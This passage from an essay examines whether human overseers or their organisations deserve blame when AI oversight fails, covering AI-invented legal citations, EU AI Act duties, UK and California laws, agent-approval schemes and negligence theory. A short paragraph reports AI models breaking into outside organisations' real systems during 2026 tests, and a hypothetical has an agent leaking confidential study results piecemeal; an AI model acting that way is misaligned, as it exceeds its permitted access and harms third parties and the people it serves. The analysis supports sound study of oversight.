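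Two months later, Judge Anna Manasco of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama did almost the reverse in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). She considered five false citations in two motions from the firm Butler Snow. William Cranford had drafted the motions and sent them to his supervisors. One of them, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford corrected typos and grammar, then signed and filed the motions. He did not normally check citations that his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, the head of the group, had let Cranford list him on both motions and had verified nothing.

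Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to give a copy of her decision to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. Earlier courts had usually imposed fines of a few thousand dollars or less, and she thought that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She did not punish two other lawyers, whose names were on one motion each, because they had played no part in preparing those motions.

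Lunsford's punishment matters most for people who design oversight. He had not used AI and did not know that Reeves had. But he ran a team in which everyone assumed somebody else was checking, and he had never told anyone to check. Manasco considered this especially serious because Lunsford was the supervisor.

The judge did not sanction Butler Snow itself. In June 2023, the firm had warned its lawyers about invented citations, required written permission to use AI for research and told them to check the results in full. After the error came to light, it hired another firm to review the five lawyers' other cases. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the judge found that the firm had acted reasonably and that there was no evidence of bad faith.

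The firm also benefited from the kind of document its lawyers had filed, because Rule 11, which presumes that a firm shares responsibility, does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence. Manasco therefore had to rely on the court's general power to discipline, which requires bad faith or something close to it. If the same citations had been in an ordinary motion, Butler Snow might have been jointly responsible. Her view of the firm is also generous, since one of its practice groups was routinely filing motions without checking all the citations, which a firm may have no way of noticing even if its policy is sound. Butler Snow said only afterwards that it would adopt a procedure for checking every citation before filing.

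The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two English cases. In one, a barrister seeking housing for a client cited a nonexistent decision, *El Gendi*. In the other, a solicitor relied on research his client had done with AI. The court held that lawyers must check AI research whether they did it themselves or received it from someone else, just as they must check a trainee's work.

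The court then said that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands these duties, and that judges in future cases will ask whether they have done so. The two lawyers avoided contempt proceedings, as the New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports, but the court referred them to their professional regulators. The warning to managers did not lead to a penalty for any manager in these cases, but it makes it harder for other firms to excuse themselves by saying that they had left the matter to individual lawyers.

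Large firms with detailed rules make the same mistake. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors in an emergency motion (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026). Its opponents had found the errors (Legal IT Insider, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). The firm said that its lawyers had not followed its AI policies and that a second review had also missed the errors. Press reports from that week mention no sanction.

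| Matter | Who failed to check | Consequence for individuals | Consequence for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | Lawyers at two firms, even after a warning | None | The two firms pay $31,100 between them |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | The lawyer who added the citations, the one who signed, and the head of the group | Reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the bar | None |
| *Ayinde* and the case heard with it | A barrister and a solicitor | Referral to regulators, but no contempt proceedings | A warning to managers about future cases |
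| Sullivan & Cromwell | The lawyers on the motion and the second reviewers | None reported in April 2026 | Apology; no sanction reported in April 2026 |

### What moves blame towards the organisation

Blame depends heavily on how hard the check was. Manasco stressed that Cranford could have found the false citations with a quick look. Cranford also had a good legal database and no quota. The Citigroup trader faced 40 screens of mixed warnings and a field that displayed the expected number for the wrong reason. When an ordinary, careful person would probably miss the error too, it makes more sense to blame the person who arranged the check than the one who carried it out.

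As in criminal cases, warnings count against whoever received them. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about invented citations, so the lawyers had little excuse. At Citigroup, auditors had warned the firm about unmonitored overrides, and its New York office already had the missing safeguard. The online pharmacy's case is closer to Citigroup's, because the pharmacy's managers had seen the blood-thinner errors and had not told the reviewer.

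An organisation is also more to blame when a lapse is its normal way of working. In *Lacey*, lawyers at two firms handled the research and none of them checked it, so choosing one to punish would have been arbitrary. Butler Snow persuaded the judge that its lapse was an isolated event. The pharmacy could not argue this if its logs showed that hardly any reviewers opened the notes.

Written policies help a firm less than Butler Snow's success suggests. Lord Reid warned in the Tesco case about schemes that exist only on paper. Sullivan & Cromwell had detailed rules and a second check, and neither stopped the errors. If the pharmacy allowed five minutes for each prescription, told reviewers about the notes and regularly tested them with planted errors, a reviewer who skipped the notes would look much more like Cranford.

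Some differences between these cases reflect who could be penalised or sued much more than who deserved more blame. A court that supervises lawyers has power over the person who signed. A financial regulator enforces many of its rules against firms. In Florida, the driver had already settled, so only the manufacturer was left to sue. Counting penalties to find out whether individuals or organisations are usually at fault would therefore partly measure which body took each case.

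### Why damages and fines do not prove a crime

In an ordinary civil case, the claimant only has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. A jury that is 60% sure the pharmacy caused the injury should find for the patient, but a criminal jury should acquit on the same evidence.

The claimant may also have less to prove. Ordinary carelessness is enough for a negligence claim, whereas an English manslaughter conviction requires exceptionally bad conduct. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless, and an employer can be vicariously liable even if its managers were not at fault. Companies also settle claims to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash in Tempe, and prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company.

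Punitive damages are the civil remedy closest to a criminal penalty. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a higher standard of proof than an ordinary civil claim requires but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The jurors in Miami therefore reached a serious conclusion about Tesla, but they did not decide whether the company or anyone in it had committed a crime. Prosecutors would have had to prove a specific offence.

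Citigroup's fines are even weaker evidence about criminal guilt. The firm agreed to settle, and the FCA classed its breaches as negligent or inadvertent. The regulators did not have to find that any director knew the alerts were useless, or even that any one person was responsible for them.

In *Ayinde*, the judges explained that a court can order lawyers who submit a false citation to pay the costs they have wasted if they were merely negligent. To hold them in contempt, the court must find that they knew the citation was false or did not honestly believe it was true. A lawyer who trusted a chatbot and checked nothing could therefore have to pay those costs without being in contempt.

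A civil case can still help a prosecutor. If the pharmacy's patient sued in the United States, the patient's lawyers could demand the trial results, the emails about the quota and the designs for the screen. Those documents might show that a manager had foreseen the injury, which a prosecutor could not learn from the reviewer's log alone.

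## What do AI laws require of the organisation that appoints an overseer?

The courts and regulators described so far judged oversight after something had gone wrong, but some newer laws set duties in advance. The most detailed of these is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems and makes the organisations that build and use them responsible for arranging it. The Act places no duties on the individual employees who oversee the systems.

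### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices, and AI in the products they cover can also be high-risk. Checking repeat prescriptions does not obviously fit Annex III, but the online pharmacy's software might count as a medical device.

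The EU AI Act's oversight rules do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The deployer's duties start on the same dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Until then, an organisation that sets up a hopeless oversight role does not break these rules, though it may break other laws.

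Under the Commission's guidelines, which were still a draft in May 2026, a company cannot take an AI system out of the high-risk category by involving a person in its decisions (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026).

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies a remaining gap in the Act. A developer can decide for itself that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for example because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But people may rely on such a system anyway, and no authority checks the developer's decision before launch.

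### What the developer must build

Article 14 of the Act requires the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use (text as amended in July 2026, from the European Commission's *Article 14* page). The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely.

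The article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves much to judgement. It sets a precise rule for one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. A regulator can easily check whether two people confirmed a match, but whether one person could "effectively" oversee 900 prescriptions a day is much more open to dispute.

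### What the deployer must arrange

Under Article 26(2), the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The 2026 amendments did not change this wording (consolidated text in Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

The four conditions rule out some common arrangements. A reviewer who needs a manager's permission to refuse a prescription lacks authority, and one who hasn't been told about the blood-thinner errors lacks training. Arguments about time and tools fit most naturally under "support". But the article sets no maximum workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the pharmacy could argue that 32 seconds per prescription was enough.

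Article 26, as adopted in 2024, also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system, and promptly tell the developer or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health or safety even when used as instructed. The pharmacy's managers had seen the same dangerous error several times. They could answer that the reviewer kept the risk acceptable, but they would then need evidence of how many such errors a reviewer catches.

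| Duty | Who has it | What it might mean at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Enable overseers to understand the system's limits | Developer | Explain that the system handles free-text notes badly |
| Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | Developer | Warn reviewers, and perhaps include a tool for planting test errors |
| Enable overseers to override or stop the system | Developer | Provide a way to refuse a prescription and to halt the queue |
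| Follow the instructions for use | Deployer | Put the notes on the main screen if the instructions require it |
| Appoint competent, trained and supported overseers with authority | Deployer | Tell reviewers about the blood-thinner errors and give them time to read the notes |
| Report risks and suspend use | Deployer | Report the errors and stop using the system until they are under control |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Deployer | Preserve any record of how long each prescription was on the screen |

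Many organisations seem to think the law requires less. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisation chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26(2). A chart doesn't prove that the person given the job could do it.

### Who can be fined

A developer or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A pharmacy chain with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a small pharmacy with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000. Article 99, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, directs authorities to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the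 company had taken.

These penalties apply to "operators", which include developers, deployers, importers and distributors. An employee who reviews an AI system's decisions is none of these. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that when an organisation uses an AI system, employees who follow its procedures and act under its control are not themselves the deployer. The organisation also remains the deployer if it hires contractors to operate the system on its behalf. The guidelines are not binding and concern a different part of the Act, but the Act has only one definition of a deployer.

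A self-employed person who chooses to use an AI system in their own one-person business, such as a pharmacist working alone, is both the deployer and the overseer, and so has the duties in Article 26.

The Act does not protect overseers from other laws. If the pharmacy's patient had died, a prosecutor could still have considered charging the reviewer with manslaughter. Telling overseers about the system's weaknesses, as Articles 14 and 26 envisage, could make them easier to convict, because it weakens the defence that the optometrist Honey Rose relied on.

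### Can a law prevent automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose automation bias and ignored, for example, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person.

Laux and Ruschemeier are more troubled by what Article 14 requires. Developers must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the article does not directly require developers to reduce it. Earlier research found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, so a developer could meet this requirement with a warning that has almost no effect. They argue that such a warning should not be enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, developers must find out whether their measures work. That reading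 fits the wording, but courts have yet to decide whether it is right.

The article also gives the duty to the developer, which controls only some of the causes. The developer designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload, the length of shifts and much of the training, all of which can affect how much people rely on a machine. At the pharmacy, the developer could warn every reviewer about automation bias but could not change the quota. Although Article 26 never mentions automation bias, Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore read it as requiring deployers to address the causes they control.

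A breach would be hard to prove, because a reviewer who approves one dangerous prescription may have trusted the system too much or misread a word. Psychologists detect excessive trust by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and repeating a workplace's decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the logs. Hundreds of two-second approvals would be strong evidence that a reviewer was not really checking, but they would not show why.

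In some jobs, people also disagree about which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose developer considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to an interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test. But one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law does not rely on this formula, so it is unclear whether an overseer who accepts the list has made a mistake. The pharmacy's case is simpler because pharmacists agree that the painkiller was dangerous for this patient.

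A strict rule could lead a developer to make its system express doubt about everything, to avoid accusations of encouraging automation bias. Reviewers would then reject sound decisions, and patients would wait longer for their drugs. Reviewers might also learn to click through the warnings, as the trader at Citigroup did.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being drafted for the Act should refer to the current state of research, so that the requirements change with the evidence. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to require it for every high-risk system, given the cost. Planting errors in a reviewer's queue would be a relatively cheap test, and the result would be more useful to a court than proof that the reviewer had read a warning.

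### Does a required role create someone to blame?

Htin argues that a regulator that requires a task no human can reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty. The overseer becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for defects in the system. Htin gives the example of social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is hurt, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

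This objection is strongest against laws that require only that a person be present. The AI Act also requires that oversight be effective and that the overseer have the necessary support. If nobody could do the pharmacy reviewer's job properly, the oversight is not effective and the pharmacy has probably not provided that support, so the impossible role is evidence against the pharmacy. But the Act does not stop managers, journalists or prosecutors from blaming the reviewer.

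Written duties can also help hold organisations responsible. In the Angrois case, the Spanish appeal court acquitted the railway's safety director partly because it found no law that clearly required another risk study. An organisation that breaches Article 26 cannot say no law required it to train and support its overseers.

Htin makes a related argument using the Learned Hand formula, an American test for negligence named after a judge. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

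B < P × L

In the earlier illustration, a second reviewer prevented about 26 harmful errors a year. Suppose the reviewer costs $60,000 and each error causes an average loss of $10,000. Hiring the reviewer avoids an expected loss of $260,000 (26 × $10,000), which is more than the reviewer costs, so the organisation is negligent if it does not do so. The calculation fails when the precaution is a person checking for something no person can see, because no amount of effort would be enough. Htin therefore wants the law to specify practical steps, such as requiring judges to write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. The burden is then the cost of those steps, and an organisation that skipped them to save money would have little excuse.

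Article 26 only partly provides this. Its requirement of "necessary support" is far less specific than the staffing rule that Skyguide's managers broke before the Überlingen collision. A French court might find it too general to count as a specific safety duty. To convict a manager who contributed indirectly to a death, prosecutors would then have to prove a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk. Even with a written duty, prosecutors must also prove causation, which was the other main weakness in the Angrois case. Htin notes that the EU's Product Liability Directive lets courts presume a causal link in civil claims when an AI system is too complex for the victim to explain, but that presumption does not apply in criminal cases.

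Precise rules can protect organisations too. Texas shields developers from liability if they comply with a recognised risk-management framework, according to Htin. If the framework doesn't address workload, a company could follow every step and still give its reviewers too little time.

### Britain's immunity for people who need not watch

Britain has taken a different approach to self-driving cars, removing the need for a person to watch them rather than defining how well that person must watch. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs a human overseer therefore does not pass the self-driving test.

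The "user-in-charge" is someone in the car who could take control but is not doing so. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, that person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as running a red light.

The immunity can end when the car signals the person to take over, but the government must set requirements designed to make that handover realistic. The person must be able to notice the signal and have enough time to respond, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. The car must signal again when the time is up and handle the situation safely if the person still does not react. The Uber car in Tempe, by contrast, sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

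After the handover period, the user-in-charge is normally liable again, even if the car is still driving itself. They are not liable if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a user-in-charge who did not respond. The defendant has to produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The immunity covers only the manner of driving, so a drunk user-in-charge can still commit an offence. Nor does it protect anyone who deliberately tampers with the equipment to use the feature where it is not authorised. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes it a new offence to switch on the feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies.

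The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places much of the responsibility on companies. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for making sure that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Giving false safety information can be a crime if it leads to death or serious injury, according to the law firm Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

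The immunity covers only a person in the vehicle, so an employee who watches these cars from a control room does not get it. The employer has the duty to deal with problems, but a prosecutor could still consider charging the employee with an ordinary offence such as gross negligence manslaughter. The immunity depends on the authorisation scheme, which the official legislation website lists as not yet in force.

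### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil claims who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

The pharmacy therefore could not tell a Californian jury that the AI system acted on its own, but it could say that the reviewer should have caught the error. If the reviewer were an employee, this argument would save the pharmacy little money, because employers are vicariously liable for their employees' negligence at work. A carmaker has more to gain from blaming a customer who was supposed to supervise the car, as Tesla did in Florida.

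| Law | What it settles | What it leaves open about the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer and deployer must make oversight effective, and an employee who oversees a system is not liable to the Act's fines | How much time and support is enough, and whether the overseer is guilty under national law |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | A user-in-charge is not to blame for the car's driving until a proper handover | The position of safety drivers and of staff who watch remotely |
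| California's AB 316 | A defendant cannot blame the AI system's autonomy | How to divide fault between the organisation and the overseer |

### When a person approves an AI agent's actions

These laws are harder to apply to AI agents. Many organisations require a person to approve some or all of an agent's actions, such as sending messages or changing files. That person has a similar role to the pharmacy's reviewer, but may see only one small step at a time.

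Baum and colleagues describe an agent that manages correspondence for the leader of a research group. It answers routine messages, arranges meetings and handles dozens of items an hour. Approving each item would take up most of the time the agent saves the leader, but if the leader reviewed them later, the agent might already have disclosed something confidential.

Harm can also build up from actions that are harmless on their own. Suppose the agent sends a journalist 20 replies over a month, each with one innocuous detail about an unpublished study. An assistant approves every reply, but together the replies reveal the study's result. It would be hard to say which approval was negligent, especially if the screen never displayed the earlier replies.

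Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to set rules before the agent starts, then inspect the results and revise the rules. A new employee would gradually learn what the group considers confidential, but nobody can rely on an agent to do so. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures in writing the rules, translating them for the system, complying with them and inspecting the results, which helps to locate responsibility. If nobody told the agent to treat unpublished results as confidential, the fault lies with whoever wrote the rules, and in an organisation that is often not the person who clicks "approve".

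Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14. The article still requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, so rules written in advance would probably not be enough without a way to intervene.

No court appears to have decided how to divide responsibility between an organisation and an employee who approved an AI agent's action. The rulings on invented legal citations are the closest, but lawyers have a personal duty to check what they file, and most people who approve an agent's actions have no such duty. A jury did divide fault between Tesla and a driver, but the driver was a customer, not an employee.

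According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA that a decision can count as automated under data protection law if it rests decisively on a machine's score, even when a person had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions. The ruling suggests that courts may disregard a reviewer whose approval is a formality, but it does not settle who pays or who is guilty when an approved action causes harm.

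During tests by several companies in 2026, AI models broke into the real computer systems of outside organisations. The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that provide them. Enforcement of those rules began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's timeline.

But the Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. As the European Commission notes in its 2025 guidelines, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulation in order to gather data. It is unclear whether that definition includes a test its designers meant to keep inside a simulation.

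## Should the overseer or the organisation bear the moral blame?

Courts and regulators can punish only those who break particular rules, so their decisions do not settle who deserves moral blame. The pharmacy's patient might still reasonably want to know whether to be angry with the reviewer who approved the painkiller, the managers who set the quota, or all of them.

### The case for blaming the organisation

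The argument for blaming the organisation has five premises:

1. A party deserves blame for a harm only if it had some control over what led to the harm and knew, or should have known, about the danger.
2. The organisation controlled how likely a lapse was, because it chose the workload, the tools and the staffing.
3. It could foresee lapses of this kind.
4. It could have prevented many of them at a reasonable cost.
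5. The overseer had little control over the conditions of the job and knew less about how the system fails.

The conclusion is that the organisation deserves blame for the harm and the overseer deserves little or none.

The fourth premise is easy to forget. Even a pharmacy with a well-designed check foresees some misses, but it has not done anything wrong.

The first four premises support blaming the organisation. Only the fifth supports excusing the overseer, and it is not true of every overseer. Managers can control an overseer's workload without controlling where the overseer looks. A safety driver can decide not to watch television, whereas the pharmacy's reviewer cannot read every note in 32 seconds.

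Kroll and colleagues, who study disasters in complex systems, recommend assuming that the people who operate and manage a system act in good faith and use their best judgement. This is sensible advice for investigators, who may otherwise blame the nearest person and never examine the workload. But it is a working assumption, not evidence about any particular person. It also applies to both managers and operators, so it cannot justify shifting blame from one group to the other.

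### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns that people often blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its designers.

One case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The reactor shut down automatically after a fault in its cooling system, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also kept the plant running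 for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Yet within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described the plant's wider problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish finds the same pattern of crediting automation for safe flights while holding pilots responsible for accidents in the crash of Air France flight 447. When Airbus introduced an earlier aircraft with similar automation, a newspaper quoted an expert who said it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". After the crash, American headlines focused on the pilots' confusion. American aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls.

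The human operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients. Technicians had typed commands in a quick sequence that triggered a software error, but the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and because the story became public only after months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. A crumple zone is more likely to form in the days after a dramatic accident, when reporters know little beyond who was at the controls.

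These cases show that the public can blame an operator while overlooking designers and managers who also contributed. Elish chose them to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often this happens. The paper is also about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Formal judgements can differ from headlines, as they did when the Paris court convicted Airbus and Air France.

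The operators in these cases may still deserve some blame. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that the pilots of flight 447 had enough information to react, although their training and the aircraft's design had left them badly prepared. The concept of a moral crumple zone applies only to someone with limited control, so whether a person is one depends partly on how much control they had. The Uber operator in Tempe is a much clearer example if she was reading messages that Uber required her to follow than if she was watching a show.

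Elish would also examine an overseer's job before judging the overseer. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) reports her view that regulators should consider the whole system of people and machines, including whether it sets operators up to fail.

### The case for blaming the overseer

A similar argument supports blaming the overseer:

1. The overseer accepted a role whose purpose was to protect other people from the system's errors.
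2. Those people relied on the overseer.
3. The overseer could have done what the role required on this occasion.
4. The overseer did not do it and had no good excuse.

The conclusion is that the overseer deserves blame, whatever the organisation also did.

Reliance matters because an approval changes how other people behave. Once the reviewer approves the painkiller, whoever packs the drugs has less reason to look for a problem, and the patient assumes somebody has checked. They might have been more careful if they had known nobody was reading the notes.

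Many lapses are also choices, such as picking up a phone, approving a page of prescriptions without opening any of them, or ignoring an alarm because the last ten were false. A bad employer can make such choices tempting, but the overseer still makes them.

Another worry is that if a badly designed job excused everyone in it, professional duties would bind people only in well-run workplaces. Hospitals are often short of staff, and most software is annoying in some way, so this excuse would be widely available. Yet patients in badly run hospitals are the ones who most need nurses to check the label.

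The first premise is weaker than it looks. The pharmacy's reviewer accepted the job without hearing about the blood-thinner errors. Managers can also raise a quota long after someone accepts a job, when that person has rent to pay and no other offer. Consent to a role is poor evidence of fairness if the person did not know what it involved or could not afford to refuse.

The third premise fails if nobody could do the job properly. A lifeguard who has to watch six beaches alone is not to blame for missing a swimmer on one while looking at another, but might be to blame for telling families that all six are safe. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the checks are not real can deserve blame for letting others believe they are. They should warn a manager or hold back the most doubtful prescriptions. Their blame for staying silent depends on what they would have risked by speaking up. A senior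 doctor who is hard to dismiss has less excuse than a temporary worker.

The two arguments are largely compatible. Someone can accept every premise about the organisation's choices and still blame an overseer who had time to check and chose not to. The arguments conflict only over how much the overseer could have known and done, which is often a factual question about the job.

### Risks that the person never noticed

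Both sides so far have assumed that people can deserve blame for failing to notice a danger. Some philosophers and lawyers deny this. In 1936 the English lawyer J.W.C. Turner argued that nobody should be criminally liable for a harm they did not foresee. *Responsibility for Unintended Consequences* (Finkelstein, 2005) describes H.L.A. Hart's reply, which persuaded most criminal lawyers. Hart imagined a workman who mends a roof in a busy town and throws bricks into the street without looking. It may never occur to him that someone could be below, but any ordinary person would have looked, and he was capable of looking.

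Hart thought people can be blamed for failing to take care if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to do so, whether or not the thought of harm crossed their mind. This differs from blaming people regardless of fault, because it excuses anyone who could not have taken that care.

Finkelstein takes Turner's side. She thinks Hart made the standard fairer by adjusting it to each person's abilities, but did not explain how someone can be responsible for a risk they were unaware of. In her view, people are responsible for what they choose to do, including side effects they foresee as reasonably likely. In *Negligence* (2009), a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*, Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan also deny that inadvertence is culpable. They argue that a person who has not thought of a risk has made no choice about it and lacks fair control over it.

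Hart would probably blame a reviewer who had five minutes for each prescription and a written warning about the notes but forgot to open them, but Alexander and Ferzan would not. If the reviewer had 32 seconds and no warning, Hart would not blame the reviewer either, because there would have been no fair opportunity to find the blood thinner. So on Hart's view, when a company cuts its overseers' time, it also removes much of the justification for blaming them.

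Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me?* compares Hart's theory of responsibility for negligence with the philosopher Joseph Raz's slightly different one, which concerns a person's "domain of secure competence". This domain covers what people can normally rely on themselves to do, such as reading a label, for an experienced pharmacist. If the pharmacist misreads one, the mistake is theirs in a way that a failure at a nearly impossible task would not be. Checking free-text notes every 32 seconds, hour after hour, is outside anyone's secure competence.

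Denying that inadvertence is culpable can excuse managers as well as workers, including a manager who never wondered how many errors a hurried reviewer misses. The managers in the invented case saw the dangerous errors and went ahead, so if they realised that the reviewer might miss some, Alexander and Ferzan could blame them. At a rival pharmacy that had never tested its system, Alexander and Ferzan might find nobody culpable. That seems too generous, because someone who sells drugs for years without wondering whether the checks work cares too little about patients. A careful reviewer who has one bad moment shows no such indifference, so Alexander and Ferzan's view is much more plausible for momentary slips than for long neglect.

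### Tracing a lapse to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame the driver for choosing to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. Someone who thinks blame requires a choice can use it to blame people for at least some lapses they did not choose.

Garvey's *What's Wrong with Involuntary Manslaughter?* describes two theories about when the state may punish a person for unknowingly creating a deadly risk. Under the prior-choice theory, the person's unawareness must have resulted from an earlier culpable choice. Under the hypothetical-choice theory, punishment depends on what the person would have chosen if they had been aware of the risk. This theory distinguishes a reviewer who would have stopped the prescription from one who would have approved it anyway. But it is hard to prove what someone would have done, and it may seem unfair to punish them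 for it.

Tracing a lapse back to an earlier choice does not always lead to the overseer. A reviewer who stays up all night playing computer games and cannot concentrate the next morning is responsible for that choice. But if the reviewer cannot concentrate in the eighth hour because managers cancelled the breaks, the choice was the managers'. These cases look the same in logs that record only the final click. Duty rosters or a complaint about missed breaks would be more useful evidence.

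Often there is no earlier choice to which blame can be traced. A reviewer may have slept well, attended every training session and still overlooked a word. *Why Criminal Responsibility for Negligence Cannot Be Indirect* (2021) argues that tracing also cannot explain why a court should judge what counted as a risk by the evidence the defendant had. Suppose two reviewers skip the same training session, and both later approve a dangerous prescription without thinking. One had a warning on the screen, while the other had no sign of danger. Only the first seems negligent, although both made the same bad choice earlier. Tracing therefore works best as a supplement. It can explain why we blame a safety driver who starts a television show and then misses a pedestrian, but not why we judge two similar slips differently.

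### Blame is not a fixed sum

Blaming the managers does not have to reduce the reviewer's share of the blame, though people often argue as if it must. Blame differs in this way from compensation, where each dollar the pharmacy ultimately pays is a dollar that nobody else has to. Michael Zimmerman's *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) argues that a person is not less responsible for an outcome merely because someone else is responsible for it too. If two people independently decide to poison the same person, neither becomes less blameworthy on learning about the other.

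Baum and colleagues apply this idea to AI oversight, writing that "Responsibility is not a pie". They consider a person who sets an AI agent's rules and a company that supplies the agent. Each can be fully answerable for the same harm, meaning that each owes an explanation to the people affected. Either can still avoid blame by showing that what happened was not wrong, or that they could not reasonably have avoided the mistake. Baum and colleagues think the person owes an explanation even when not at fault, because the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They say their account needs further work before it can cover an institution in that position, but the distinction between owing an explanation and deserving blame is useful at the pharmacy. The managers owe the patient an honest account of the trials and the quota, even before anyone has decided how much blame they deserve.

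The quota excuses the reviewer because it left too little time to read, not because blaming the managers leaves less blame for the reviewer. The excuse would be equally good if a power cut had caused the backlog and no manager had done anything wrong. However outrageous the quota, it would not excuse a reviewer who had only ten prescriptions to check that afternoon.

One could reasonably object to Zimmerman that when a harm needed two contributions, each person might be responsible for only part of it. Even if that is right, the reduction in responsibility depends on how much the person contributed, not on whether the other contribution came from a bad manager or bad luck.

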